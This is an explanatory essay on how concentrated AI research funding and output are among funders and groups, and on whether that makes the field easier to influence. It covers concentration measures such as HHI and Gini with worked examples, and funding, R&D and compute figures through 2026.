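# How concentrated AI research is among funders and groups, and whether that makes the field easier to influence

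## The argument that concentrated research can be steered

Governments, foundations and companies pay for artificial intelligence (AI) research, and universities, institutes and company laboratories do it. The field is concentrated if a few funders supply most of the money or a few groups produce most of the work. This matters to anyone who wants to change the field, because a handful of organisations looks easier to persuade than many thousands of researchers.

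Luke Muehlhauser and Jonah Sinick (2014) made this argument in one sentence of a blog post about the size of the AI field, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, and dated 28 January 2014. If most funding comes from relatively few funders, or relatively few groups produce most of the research, they wrote, then those funders or groups "may represent high-value leverage points" for changing the field as a whole, for example by making it more concerned with the long-term social consequences of AI. This was one of two reasons they gave for wanting to know the field's size. The other was forecasting, since they considered dollars, researcher-years and computing power better predictors of progress than calendar years.

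That sentence contains two claims, and the first could be true without the second. The first is that a few actors account for most of the money or most of the work. The second is that, where shares are that uneven, influencing those few actors will influence the rest. A field might consist almost entirely of three companies that no outsider can persuade. A field with hundreds of funders might still change direction within a couple of years because somebody published a method that everyone wanted to copy. So even very uneven shares don't establish that a field is easy to influence. The post offers no argument for either claim, and introduces the first with "if" and the second with "may".

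### What the post measured

Muehlhauser and Sinick compared AI with computer science as a whole. They preferred ratios to raw totals because a database that overcounts AI papers probably overcounts computer science papers too, so part of the error cancels. Most of their counts came from Microsoft Academic Search, a search engine for academic papers that Microsoft has since closed. It listed natural language, machine learning and computer vision separately from "artificial intelligence", so they gave each figure with and without those three subjects.

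| What they counted | AI heading alone, as a share of computer science | With the neighbouring subjects added |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 16% | 39% |
| Journals | 8% | 13% |
| Publications, 2005–2010 | about 10% | about 20% |
| "Top conferences" | about 10% | 16% |
| Organisations | 63% | 192% |

Prizes supported the same conclusion as publications. The Turing Award is the best-known prize in computer science, and six of the 46 awards (13%) had gone to AI work. From all this evidence they estimated roughly 10%, but called the exercise "quick and dirty".

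The two authors acknowledged that the organisation counts do not fit. They called the gap a puzzle, suggested that the database might count organisations inconsistently, and gave the figure little weight. At least some of the gap has a simpler explanation, which is that a count of organisations gives a department with one AI paper the same weight as a laboratory with a thousand, and adding up four headings probably counts many institutions several times. This hardly matters for judging the size of the field, but it matters a good deal for judging concentration, because the number of organisations does not show how much each of them does.

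The funding estimate uses figures from one agency, the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of the country's academic science. In 2011 the NSF had $636 million for computer science, of which $169 million went to its Information and Intelligent Systems division. The NSF's call for proposals, *Information and Intelligent Systems (IIS)*, lists the division's three core programmes as Cyber-Human Systems, Information Integration and Informatics, and Robust Intelligence. Muehlhauser and Sinick took Robust Intelligence to be the AI programme. They had no breakdown by programme, so they assumed that each got a third, which gave $56 million for AI, or 9% of the NSF's computer science money.

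The guess depends on what counts as AI. AI Impacts' *Funding of AI Research* (2017), a follow-up by a research project on the future of AI, quotes the NSF's description of the division, which lists machine learning, robotics, computer vision and language processing among the things it funds. Counting the whole division as AI would triple the estimate, to about 27%. The estimate also depends on what counts as computer science. In the follow-up's table, the division's share of the computer science budget drops from 26.5% in 2011 to 18.8% in 2012. The NSF budget for those years shows that the 2012 total included $283.84 million for "advanced cyberinfrastructure", which the 2011 total apparently left out. Without that item, the division's share in 2012 was still about 27%, so the drop is not evidence of a retreat from AI.

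A more basic problem is that $56 million out of $636 million is AI's share of one funder's budget. Measuring concentration requires that funder's share of all AI funding, and the post had no figure for the total. Muehlhauser and Sinick listed other large American sources they had not yet looked into: the Office of Naval Research, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, and companies such as Microsoft, Google and IBM. They also had not looked at any funders outside the United States.

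These omissions were substantial. The NITRD programme, which coordinates federal research on networking and information technology, gave 2012 estimates of $1,138 million for the NSF and $694 million for the Department of Defense. Both totals cover far more than AI, so they can't replace the missing AI figures, but they show a defence budget more than half the size of the NSF's. Three years after the post, AI Impacts still listed public funding outside the US, and private funding other than investment in start-ups, as missing data. The post gives a fair idea of AI's size relative to computer science around 2011, but it doesn't measure how concentrated the field was.

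### How money reaches AI research, and what comes out

Here, a funder is whoever pays for the research, and a research group is the unit that does it, such as a university department or a company team. People usually identify a group by the institution its authors name on their papers. The way money passes from funder to group affects how visible the funding is and how much say the funder has.

In a competitive grant, an agency announces a programme, researchers propose projects, and outside experts judge the proposals. The researchers choose the question, within the programme's limits. Under a contract, the funder orders a piece of research and expects to receive the results. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, the handbook national statistical offices use to count research spending, treats this distinction as basic. It calls a grant a "transfer", which gives the funder no significant rights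 over the results, and a contract an "exchange" of money for results. Much AI research involves neither, because companies pay their own staff to do it, and this in-house research often leaves no grant record.

Gifts and donated computing power are even harder to trace. If a donor gives a university money specifically for research, the OECD manual counts it as external funding. If the donor doesn't require this and the university chooses to spend the money on research, it counts as the university's own. Donated laboratory equipment is left out of research totals because no money changes hands. The manual does not discuss free time on a company's computers, but the same logic would exclude it, even where a university group could not run its experiments without it. Money can also be counted twice, as when an agency pays a firm that passes part of the work and money to a second firm. For these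 reasons, the manual recommends asking the organisations that do research where their money came from, rather than asking funders where it went.

AI researchers publish papers, as other scientists do, but they also release datasets for training and testing systems, software that others build on, and models, which are the trained systems that answer questions or label images. Concentration can differ considerably between these kinds of output. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual statistical survey, found that industry alone produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025 and academia alone produced one. It also counted about 5.6 million AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, of which roughly 207,000 had drawn even slight interest from other users.

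The choice of what to count affects both numbers. The research organisation Epoch AI picks the notable models by hand, for reasons such as record performance or historical importance, so its list favours organisations that can afford to build frontier models. Most of the GitHub projects are personal or experimental. The list of groups also depends on how laboratories are assigned to their owners. Stanford HAI counts the work of DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google owns, as Google's.

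### Concentration, dominance and leverage

Concentration describes how shares are distributed, and a single number can express it, such as the combined share of the five largest funders. Dominance means that others depend on an actor. Leverage means that someone can influence that actor and, through it, the field. Most of the argument's difficulty lies in showing that concentration leads to dominance and that dominance leads to leverage, and people easily skip these steps.

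The sociologist Richard Emerson gave the standard account of dependence. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, objected to the habit of calling a person or a group "powerful" without saying over whom. Power, on his account, belongs to a relation between two actors. The dependence of A on B grows with how much A wants the things that B controls, and it shrinks as A finds other ways of getting them. The power of B over A then equals the dependence of A on B:

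$$P_{BA} = D_{AB}$$

Jaquette's university lecture notes, *Resource Dependence Theory Part I, Emerson's Theory of Power*, illustrate this with a professor who wants research money and a foundation that gives it. Suppose the foundation supplies 30% of all the money in the field. If the professor could get the same grant from four other places, the foundation has little power over her. If nobody else funds her kind of work, it has a lot of power over her, even though its share is still 30%. A foundation can also depend on a laboratory, if only that laboratory can produce a result the foundation wants.

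In *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), Pfeffer and Salancik applied this way of thinking to whole organisations. In Jaquette's summary, their theory adds that a supplier must have discretion over a resource to gain control through it. Every organisation needs electricity, but an electricity company cannot refuse to sell it, and so gains little control over its customers. A public agency that holds a very large share of a field's grant money may likewise have limited room to steer the field, if its rules oblige it to fund whatever the outside reviewers rank highest.

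AI researchers can depend on companies without receiving grants from them. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) argues that groups without industrial-scale computing power can study efficient methods or smaller models, but may be unable to reproduce or challenge what companies claim about frontier systems. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) describes a wider worry that companies which control data, computing power and skilled staff help to determine which questions AI researchers examine. Muehlhauser and Sinick's 2014 post makes much the same causal claim, but treats it as an opportunity for people who care about long-term consequences. But if a few companies do shape the field, they are presumably already doing so for their own reasons, and a newcomer with a different aim has to compete with them.

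Donella Meadows, a systems analyst, defined leverage points in *Places to Intervene in a System* (1997) as places in a complex system where a small shift in one thing can produce big changes in everything. She ranked nine kinds, with the mindset behind the system's goals first, the goals themselves second, the system's rules fourth, and numbers such as subsidies and budgets last. By that ranking, a funder who increases an AI budget by a tenth has less effect than one who changes what counts as a good proposal. Meadows drew the list from experience, warned that generalising about complex systems is dangerous, and did not test it on research fields, so it is only a source of hypotheses.

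She also repeated a story from her teacher Jay Forrester, who said that when he identified the leverage point in a company, he would find everyone there already pushing it the wrong way. The same could happen in AI research, where a funder persuaded that AI will be momentous might respond by paying for faster development.

When the post came out, MIRI was still struggling to get any actor to move at all. A week earlier Muehlhauser, then its director, had discussed strategy with Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher. In the paraphrased notes, *01-21-2014 conversation between Jacob Steinhardt and Luke Muehlhauser on MIRI strategy* (Steinhardt and Muehlhauser, 2014), Steinhardt suggests that differences of culture and communication may be a bigger obstacle to engaging other researchers than the length of the argument. He would have started from badly engineered software and society's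 growing reliance on autonomous systems. Muehlhauser replied that he had once drafted something similar, and that some people were not excited about the framing. Concentration would have reduced the number of people MIRI had to convince without making each of them any easier to convince.

### What would count as a change

The phrase "more concerned with the long-term social consequences of AI" vaguely describes a state of mind. "Long-term" at first referred mostly to the prospect of machines far more capable than people. Writers later used it for anything with lasting effects, including effects on international security that might begin quite soon. Finding out whether anyone has steered the field requires something observable, and the obvious candidates are the topics researchers study, the money funders spend, and the rules organisations adopt.

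Topics are the measure closest to what the post meant. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, give many examples of research meant to keep AI robust and beneficial, and one could count how many papers address such problems each year. However, a researcher who learns that a funder likes the word "safety" can add it to the first paragraph of a proposal and carry on as before, so the count could include relabelled work. It would also need to show whether topics moved in the direction that those seeking influence wanted. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports evidence that industry's dominance has already affected what safety researchers investigate, which would be a change of topic that MIRI did not ask for.

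Funding is easier to compare over time, and it shows why the argument was attractive. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* estimates that in 2014 two organisations, MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, did almost all the work on AI safety and spent $1.75 million between them. The estimate for 2015 is $3.3 million, and for 2016 perhaps $6.6 million, across more than 50 organisations. By comparison, the guess for the NSF's spending on AI in 2011 is $56 million. If the NSF had spent a twentieth of that on safety, the $2.8 million would have exceeded the 2014 spending of the two organisations combined. But when safety spending is so small, it can double without changing the rest of the field.

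Rules include the conditions a funder attaches to grants, the statements a conference asks authors to provide, and the tests a company requires before it releases a model. Unlike a shift in interest, a rule usually has a known date and a text one can read, but these don't show whether people follow it in earnest.

All of these measures need a baseline, and only a rough one exists for the years around 2014. *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, by GiveWell, an American organisation that advises donors, records an impression that philanthropists were paying the subject little attention and that mainstream computer scientists had not seemed to engage much with its arguments. Growth since then is easy to find, but crediting it to a few large funders or groups requires some idea of how the field would have developed without them.

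## How to calculate shares and concentration

Muehlhauser and Sinick had one agency's budget but no total for the field, so they could not calculate any funder's share of AI research. Calculating shares takes a few minutes once you have a list of funders or groups with a figure for each, but making the list is harder. It requires deciding which research is AI research, what to count, which names belong to the same organisation, and how to divide credit for joint work. Any of these decisions can change how concentrated the field looks, and some of them change which organisation ranks first.

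### Drawing a boundary around AI

One way to decide which papers count as AI research is to search for words. In *Oil & Water?*, Duede, Dolan and colleagues (2024) wanted to find every paper that engages with AI in any way, including philosophical criticism. They began with a few obvious terms such as "machine learning", used a program to find the ten terms closest in use to each, and asked AI experts to add terms and remove ambiguous ones, such as "ML", which can mean millilitre, and "convolutional", which mathematicians use for things unrelated to AI. They then repeated the expansion and checking twice. A paper counted if its abstract contained at least one term from the final list. By that test, nearly 9% of the 2022 papers in their 20 fields engaged with AI. This rule gives a hospital study that used machine learning the same weight as a paper that introduces a new learning method, which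 spreads the shares over many more organisations.

Subject categories are quicker to use. Papers on arXiv, a website where researchers post work that often hasn't been reviewed yet, carry category labels. Duede and colleagues counted four of these categories as AI (artificial intelligence, neural computing and two kinds of machine learning) to train their word-finding program. The AI Index (2021) counted seven, adding language, computer vision and robotics. A company whose researchers mostly work on vision would lose much of its share under the shorter list. Either list can also miss applications of AI in other sciences, as *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020) points out. That paper identifies terms that are unusually common in the core AI categories, then looks for papers elsewhere on arXiv that use them heavily.

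Selecting papers by venue works much like selecting them by category, because every paper in the chosen journals and conferences counts as AI research. This method misses AI papers in general science journals and includes papers on other subjects that appear in AI journals.

The remaining option is a trained classifier, a program that learns to recognise AI papers from examples. Lu (2023), in *An Ensemble Approach for Research Article Identification*, combined several models and improved on an existing search-term method by 0.15 on the F1 score. This score combines precision, *P*, the fraction of selected papers that really are about AI, with recall, *R*, the fraction of AI papers that the method finds:

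$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

That is a large gain on a scale from 0 to 1. But the score measures agreement with the people who labelled the test papers, and they also had to decide what counts as AI.

The total number of AI papers depends heavily on where the field's boundary is drawn, as two editions of the same annual survey show. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023) gave about 496,000 AI papers for 2021. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) gave about 242,000 for 2022, up 1.1% on the year before, which implies about 240,000 for 2021. Between the two editions, the Georgetown University research centre that supplied the data had changed both its sources and its method. Stanford HAI said the numbers differed "slightly", but the count for 2021 had fallen by more than half. The editions also differ on the trend in AI conference papers,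 which had been declining since 2019 according to the 2023 edition but rose by 39% between 2020 and 2021 according to the 2024 edition.

Muehlhauser and Sinick hoped that ratios would cancel errors of this sort, and sometimes they do. Industry's share of AI papers was 7.2% for 2021 in the earlier edition and 7.9% for 2022 in the later one. But the share of non-profit organisations, which included hospitals in the earlier edition, fell from 13.6% to 2.6%, a drop that one year of real change can hardly explain.

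Papers on the border between two fields are even harder to classify. In *When AI Classifies*, Cheng and Schintler (2026) looked for AI papers within public administration, the academic study of how governments work. They applied the same AI terms in five ways across Web of Science, a database that sorts whole journals into subjects, and OpenAlex, an open catalogue whose software sorts individual papers. The searches each found between 133 and 959 papers. The largest set came from searching titles, abstracts and authors' keywords in Web of Science. Only two of its papers were also among the 494 that OpenAlex's software had tagged with AI concepts. Public administration journals were prominent in the first set, and online repositories and technical journals in the second.

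This is probably close to the worst case. Cheng and Schintler could match only papers that had a digital object identifier, a permanent reference number, and 43% of the OpenAlex set had none. The two databases also defined public administration differently, so the AI terms explain only part of the mismatch. More reassuringly, the main findings of *Quantifying the Benefit of Artificial Intelligence for Scientific Research* (2023) largely held under two other definitions of AI papers, one based on frequent AI terms and the other on four arXiv categories. But those findings concern AI's use across the sciences. A ranking of funders or groups may be more sensitive to the definition, since adding or removing a few hundred papers can change it.

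### What to count, and whom to credit

Spending is the natural measure of a funder's share, but companies seldom report research spending separately. Papers are easy to count, but counting them leaves out unpublished work. Counting models or measuring computing power captures more of what companies do, but underweights theory and other research that costs little to run.

Weighting papers by citations is meant to account for their importance, but a few papers can decide the result. *Whose fairness?* (Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) covers 692 papers on bias in AI systems, with a median of 9 citations and a mean of 93.5. The three most cited papers had 14,541 citations between them, about 22% of the total. A funder that paid for those three would rank high by citations but could rank low by number of papers.

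The next step is to standardise names. In *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, a study of mathematicians who disclose using AI, Jin, Ke and Sui (2026) merged variants such as "University of Cambridge" and "Cambridge University". If a variant is missed, one large organisation looks like two smaller ones. Shrestha and colleagues made the opposite mistake by identifying authors by name alone, so two people with the same name were counted as one person with a longer list of papers.

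Whether to count a laboratory with its parent company depends on who makes the decisions that an outsider wants to change. The two should be counted together if the parent sets the research budget, but separately if the laboratory's director chooses the topics and the parent rarely interferes. The same applies to agencies of one government. The NSF and DARPA both spend federal money, but somebody who persuades a programme manager at one has no influence over the other.

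Joint work needs a rule for dividing credit. Full counting gives a whole point to each country or institution involved. Stanford HAI counts countries this way, so a paper with two American authors and one Chinese author adds one to each country's total. Fractional counting by author would give the United States two-thirds of a point and China one-third. Jin and colleagues used both rules in one study: each of a paper's *m* authors counts for 1/*m* in the country totals, while every institution named on the paper gets a full point. Either rule can be sensible, but shares calculated under different rules are not comparable.

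### The formulas

Let $x_i$ be the amount credited to actor *i*, in whatever unit. The actor's share is that amount divided by the total:

$$s_i = \frac{x_i}{\sum_j x_j}$$

With the actors in order from the largest down, the top-*k* share is the sum of the first *k* shares:

$$C_k = s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_k$$

The top-3 share is easy to explain, but it doesn't show how the total is divided among the three. It is 90% when three funders have 30% each, and also when one has 88% and the other two have 1% each.

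The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) squares every share before adding, which gives large actors more weight:

$$HHI = \sum_i s_i^2$$

If each paper has one funder, the HHI is the chance that two papers drawn at random have the same one (the first paper goes back into the pile before the second draw). Its inverse is the effective number of actors:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{HHI}$$

A field with four equal funders has an HHI of 0.25 and an effective number of 4. A field with fifty unequal funders and the same HHI is equally concentrated by this measure.

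The Gini coefficient measures inequality among the *n* actors on the list. With the shares numbered from the smallest up this time, the formula that Duede and colleagues use works out as

$$G = \frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} i\,s_i - \frac{n+1}{n}$$

They used the Gini coefficient to ask whether AI papers had spread evenly through the journals of each field, and it suits that question. But it is a poor measure of how many funders someone would have to persuade. If three funders each pay for a third of the research in a field, the Gini coefficient is 0, its lowest value, because their shares are equal. The HHI is 0.333 and the effective number of funders is 3.

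The Gini coefficient also depends heavily on who gets onto the list. When actors with nothing join it, so that the list grows from *n* to *N*, the coefficient becomes

$$G_N = 1 - \frac{n}{N}(1 - G_n)$$

If 97 organisations that fund no research are added to the three equal funders, the Gini coefficient rises from 0 to 0.97. The HHI stays at 0.333 because the funders' shares haven't changed.

### A worked example

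Imagine a field in which five funders, A to E, support 1,000 papers. A supports 500 of them, B 200, C 150, D 100 and E 50. The HHI is

$$0.50^2 + 0.20^2 + 0.15^2 + 0.10^2 + 0.05^2 = 0.325$$

and the effective number is 3.1. Now suppose that A pays for many papers that few people cite, so that the shares of citations are 25%, 30%, 25%, 15% and 5%. By citations the field looks less concentrated, and B leads it.

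A count of papers would miss a company that does research in-house and publishes none of it. If that company does as much work as the other five funders fund together, including its work halves each of their shares and gives the company 50%.

| | Published papers | Citations | Papers plus the company's unpublished work |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| B | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| C | 15% | 25% | 7.5% |
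| D | 10% | 15% | 5% |
| E | 5% | 5% | 2.5% |
| Company | – | – | 50% |
| Top-3 share | 85% | 80% | 85% |
| HHI | 0.325 | 0.240 | 0.331 |
| Effective number | 3.1 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Gini | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

The first and last columns have the same top-3 share and almost the same HHI, so those figures don't show the difference the company makes. A campaign aimed at A reaches half the research in the first case and a quarter in the last, and a search of published papers would never find the biggest actor in the last case.

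The same example shows how mistakes in naming or crediting funders can distort the HHI. If A's papers appear under two spellings of its name, 250 under each, the HHI falls from 0.325 to 0.200 and the field seems to have five effective funders. Merging two actors with shares *a* and *b* raises the HHI by exactly 2*ab*. If B and C turn out to have the same owner, the HHI rises by 0.06 to 0.385, and the effective number of funders drops to 2.6.

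Suppose that B, C and D had jointly funded all 450 papers that the example divides among them. Full counting credits each of the three with all 450, which raises the total to 1,900 and lowers A's share to 26% and the HHI to 0.24. Fractional counting leaves A at 50%, gives B, C and D 15% each, and puts the HHI at 0.32. Fractional counting is better here because its credits add up to the number of papers, but it still involves a guess, since a list of funders' names does not show how much each paid.

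### Two studies from 2026

Comparing Gini coefficients calculated from different lists can mislead, as the July 2026 study of AI bias research shows. Shrestha and colleagues found an institutional Gini of 0.59 when they counted all authors and 0.39 when they counted only first authors, using first authorship as a sign of who led the work. They concluded that leadership is more broadly distributed than participation.

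But the first figure covers 703 institutions and the second only 369. The other 334 supplied co-authors but no first author, so their score for leadership is zero, and leaving them out makes leadership look more equal than it was. Putting them back with the formula for a longer list gives

$$1 - \frac{369}{703}(1 - 0.3867) \approx 0.68$$

Over the same 703 institutions, then, leadership is more unequal than participation, which reverses the conclusion.

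The counting rule also changes which institution ranks first. In the largest part of the collection, 319 papers on general methods for fairness, Google leads with 18.6% when all authors count. When only first authors count, Carnegie Mellon University leads with 15.8% and Google has 9.6%. These percentages seem to be shares of the leading institutions' work only. Among the papers on bias in data arranged as networks, the University of Virginia has 75% of the first-author contributions and Oxford has the other 25%, yet the country figures for the same papers give China and Germany 10.5% each. Leaving smaller institutions out of the denominator inflates the share of every institution that remains.

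Shrestha and colleagues also report a Gini of 0.784 across 52 countries, with a 95% interval from 0.740 to 0.788. To get the interval, they randomly resampled their collection of papers 10,000 times, allowing repeats, and recalculated the coefficient each time. The estimate is near the top of the interval, probably because a country with a single paper is missing from about 37% of the samples, and leaving out such countries tends to lower the Gini. The interval covers only chance variation in which papers entered the collection, not the effects of the search terms or of using databases that mostly index work in English.

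The Gini coefficient can vary widely with the length of the period measured, as the August 2026 study of AI in mathematics shows. Jin and colleagues studied people who use AI rather than people who develop it. They identified 1,712 papers, posted between March and 20 August, whose authors disclosed that AI had helped with the mathematics itself. The institutional Gini was 0.606 for the whole period but ranged from 0.291 to 0.471 for single months.

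They attribute the difference to repeated participation. Suppose one university posts a paper every month for six months, and a different university also posts one each month. Two institutions have equal output in each month, so the monthly Gini is 0. Over the half-year, one university has six papers and six others have one each, so the Gini is 0.36. The HHI instead falls from 0.50 in each month to 0.29 for the half-year. A pooled HHI can never exceed the average of the monthly values, weighted by each month's output. Whether pooled data look more concentrated therefore depends partly on the index.

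The Gini coefficients for authors are harder to explain. The pooled value is 0.449, and the monthly values run from 0.320 to 0.481, with May above the pooled figure. Repeat appearances may explain why most months are lower, but they can't explain why the values are so high. Of the 2,764 authors, 83.6% appear on one paper and 11.4% on two. Even if all 37 authors with more than four papers had 20 each, the maximum, a Gini based on whole papers would stay below 0.3. The published figure probably uses the 1/*m* weights, which give a sole author ten times the credit of someone in a team of ten. If so, the coefficient partly measures differences in team size.

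### Missing data and ranges

When data are missing, most people drop the unknown cases and divide by what is left. That assumes the missing work resembles the rest. Stanford HAI could not assign a country to 39.3% of AI publications in 2024, and credited 17.8% to China. If none of the unknown papers were Chinese, China's share is 17.8%. If the same proportion were Chinese as among the known papers, it is 29%, and if all of them were, it is 57%. Missing data also make changes over time hard to interpret. The American share fell by three percentage points in the year the unknown share jumped, and Stanford HAI thinks the jump probably reflects changes in the database's coverage.

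For funders, the assumption that missing work resembles the rest is usually wrong, because much of what is missing is in-house company research.

The error from missing actors depends on their size, and small ones barely affect the HHI. In the bias study, the United States had 48.7% of first-authored papers, and China, the United Kingdom and Germany had 7.4%, 6.8% and 5.6%. The squares of these shares add up to 0.250. If none of the other 48 countries had more than Germany, together they can add at most 0.018, which is their combined share of 31.5% multiplied by Germany's 5.6%. The effective number of countries is therefore between 3.7 and 4.0, however the 31.5% is divided among the other 48.

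A missing large actor is another matter. Let *c* be the company's unknown share of all research in the invented field. The index is then

$$HHI = 0.325\,(1-c)^2 + c^2$$

As *c* rises from zero, the HHI at first falls because the company takes share from A. It reaches a minimum of about 0.245 when the company does a quarter of the work, and returns to its starting value of 0.325 when the company does 49%. The company becomes the largest actor once it passes one-third, when the field still looks less concentrated than it did without the company.

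It is therefore better to report a range and name the leader at each end. The range comes from repeating the calculation under every boundary, unit and counting rule that a reasonable person might choose, and under high and low guesses for unpublished work. In the worked example, the three columns give between 3.0 and 4.2 effective funders, and the leader is A, B or the company, depending on the column. Averaging the three would hide this change of leader, which anyone planning to approach a funder most needs to know about. The list of shares should be published with the index so that readers who would merge different names or draw another boundary can redo the calculation.

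## Budgets, company spending and computing power

Some real companies resemble the invented one in the last example, which did half the research and published none of it. Much of the money for AI research passes through companies that publish no list of projects, so anyone looking for the largest funders has to combine grant data, company accounts and estimates of who has the computer chips. These sources overlap and use different units, so a single table of shares isn't possible, but they narrow down who the largest funders could be.

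### Public grants

The OECD estimated that public research agencies' spending on AI projects rose from $207 million in 2001 to nearly $3.6 billion in 2019, according to Science|Business' *EU, NIH, NSF are the world’s largest public funders of artificial intelligence* (2021). The largest funders were the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research; the NSF; and the EU's framework programme, which funds research across Europe.

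Some of that seventeenfold rise could come from better records, since several agencies had no data for some of the years. The OECD therefore also calculated a total for only the agencies with reliable data from 2008 to 2018, leaving out a Canadian, a Spanish, a Japanese and a Dutch funder. Spending by the rest rose from $525 million to $2.2 billion, or about 15% a year, compared with 17% in the longer series, so gaps in the data probably explain little of the increase. Inflation explains some of it, because the OECD used current prices.

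The NIH's high rank depends on what counts as AI research. Many of its AI grants presumably pay for using machine learning on scans or patient records, so someone who wants to change how researchers develop AI may gain less from persuading the NIH than its rank suggests. A ranking also doesn't show whether the top three funders supplied 40% of the grants or 80%.

Grant records have one advantage over the other evidence in this section because they link a named agency to a named project. But they don't cover in-house research, which was already large by 2019.

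### Investment, capital spending and research spending

In 2021, US government agencies outside defence allocated $1.5 billion to AI, and the European Commission planned to spend €1 billion, or about $1.2 billion. Industry worldwide spent more than $340 billion, over 200 times the US agencies' allocation.

The ratio is a misleading guide to research spending because it compares part of one government with every company in the world, and because "spending on AI" covers far more than research. It includes, for example, a bank buying a chatbot for its customers. OpenAI spent about $19 billion on research and development in 2025, according to its accounts, and it would take nearly 18 companies spending that much to reach $340 billion. AI companies are very unlikely to have spent anything close to that on research in 2021.

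Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $1.5 billion on DeepMind in 2019, as much as all US civilian agencies together allocated to AI in 2021. Neither amount went only to research, but comparing the cost of a laboratory with public budgets is more informative than a broader comparison. In the EU, by one estimate, companies accounted for 67% of AI investment and the public sector for 33%. Private spending is therefore two times or two hundred times as large as public spending, depending on which countries and kinds of spending one counts.

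Much of the confusion comes from treating investment, capital spending and research spending as the same thing. Investment usually means money that investors pay for a stake in a company, which the company may keep for years. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had raised $141.1 billion by mid-2026, and Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reports that it still held $112.4 billion in cash. A table of annual investment would count the money in the year it arrived, whether or not the company had spent it on research.

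Capital spending pays for things that last, such as buildings and chips. Epoch AI puts 2025 capital spending at roughly $110 billion for Microsoft, $90 billion for Google and $72 billion for Meta. These companies do not report how much of this spending is for AI, and the chips they buy serve customers as well as researchers. Amazon's total also includes warehouses for its retail business.

Research spending is the annual cost of the staff, computing power and materials used for research and development (R&D). Of these quantities, it is the most comparable to an agency's grant budget, although companies also include the cost of developing products.

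The same dollar can appear under all of these headings. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026) explains that Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic and also sell it computing power. Google might invest a dollar in Anthropic, which uses it to rent Google's chips for an experiment, and Google might then spend the rent on more chips. That dollar would be counted as an investment, a research expense and capital spending. Adding the totals would give three dollars for one dollar's worth of research.

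### What two frontier developers spend on research

The best figures for any frontier developer come from a leak. Zitron published figures from OpenAI's audited accounts in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, and wrote that the Financial Times had independently verified the documents. Garfinkle (2026) also credits the story to Zitron and the Financial Times in *OpenAI’s balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business*. The figures are therefore more trustworthy than those from the usual unnamed sources, though OpenAI did not publish them.

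| OpenAI's costs, billions of dollars | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 |
| Cost of revenue (mainly serving customers) | 2.65 | 7.50 |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 |
| General and administrative | 0.91 | 1.57 |
| Total | 12.48 | 34.00 |

The company's R&D spending more than doubled in a year to $19.18 billion, though its share of costs fell from 63% to 56%. Public agencies' grants would have had to grow to more than five times the OECD's 2019 count within six years to match that, although a company's R&D includes product work that no agency would fund.

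The $38.5 billion loss that Zitron's headline refers to is a poor guide to research spending because it reflects a $41.55 billion charge for changes in the value of financial instruments.

Anthropic's figures are official but less direct. They come from its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October 2026, which an American company must submit before it sells shares to the public. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) uses the filing to work out how Anthropic divided the $8.95 billion it spent on computing power in the first half of 2026. Serving paying customers took $2.38 billion and free access to Claude at most $0.64 billion, by the outlet's estimate. That leaves at least $5.93 billion, or 66%, for training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude.

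The $5.93 billion excludes researchers' pay, so total R&D spending was probably higher. Other figures from the filing give a rough upper limit. Anthropic had revenue of $16.29 billion and an operating loss of $0.69 billion, so its operating costs were about $17 billion. Subtracting the cost of serving customers, and about $3 billion for marketing and fees to companies that resell Claude, leaves roughly $11.5 billion for R&D and administration. Anthropic's R&D spending for the half-year was therefore between about $6 billion and $11.5 billion.

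The same method can be used to compare Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026) gives Anthropic's revenue as $4.59 billion and its operating loss as $8.06 billion, so its total costs were about $12.6 billion, including a $1.5 billion legal settlement. OpenAI spent about 50% more than that on R&D alone.

The accounts of OpenAI and Anthropic alone are not enough to calculate a top-5 share. Google and Meta run their frontier laboratories inside much larger businesses, so Google's total R&D figure, for example, would include work on maps and phones. The OpenAI and Anthropic accounts also don't break spending down by research topic. They show that OpenAI's R&D budget grew by $11 billion, but not whether any of that went to safety.

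### Who owns the chips

Estimates of computing power cover more companies than the accounts do. Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents, named after Nvidia's H100 chip. A chip that can do twice as many calculations per second as an H100 counts as two. The comparison uses each chip's highest specified speed for calculations with 8-bit numbers, which are short and quick to process, so it does not show exactly how useful a chip would be for a particular experiment.

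Epoch AI first estimates how many chips exist, mainly by combining the makers' revenue with average prices. It then works out who bought them, which is harder. Nvidia supplies most of the world's AI computing power and has repeatedly told investors that its large cloud customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. Financial analysts estimate how much each of these customers buys, and they put Microsoft at about 19% of Nvidia's total revenue in 2024. Data centres produced about 88% of that revenue. Epoch AI assumes that Microsoft bought only data-centre products from Nvidia, so it estimates Microsoft's share of data-centre sales at 0.19 divided by 0.88, or a little over 21%.

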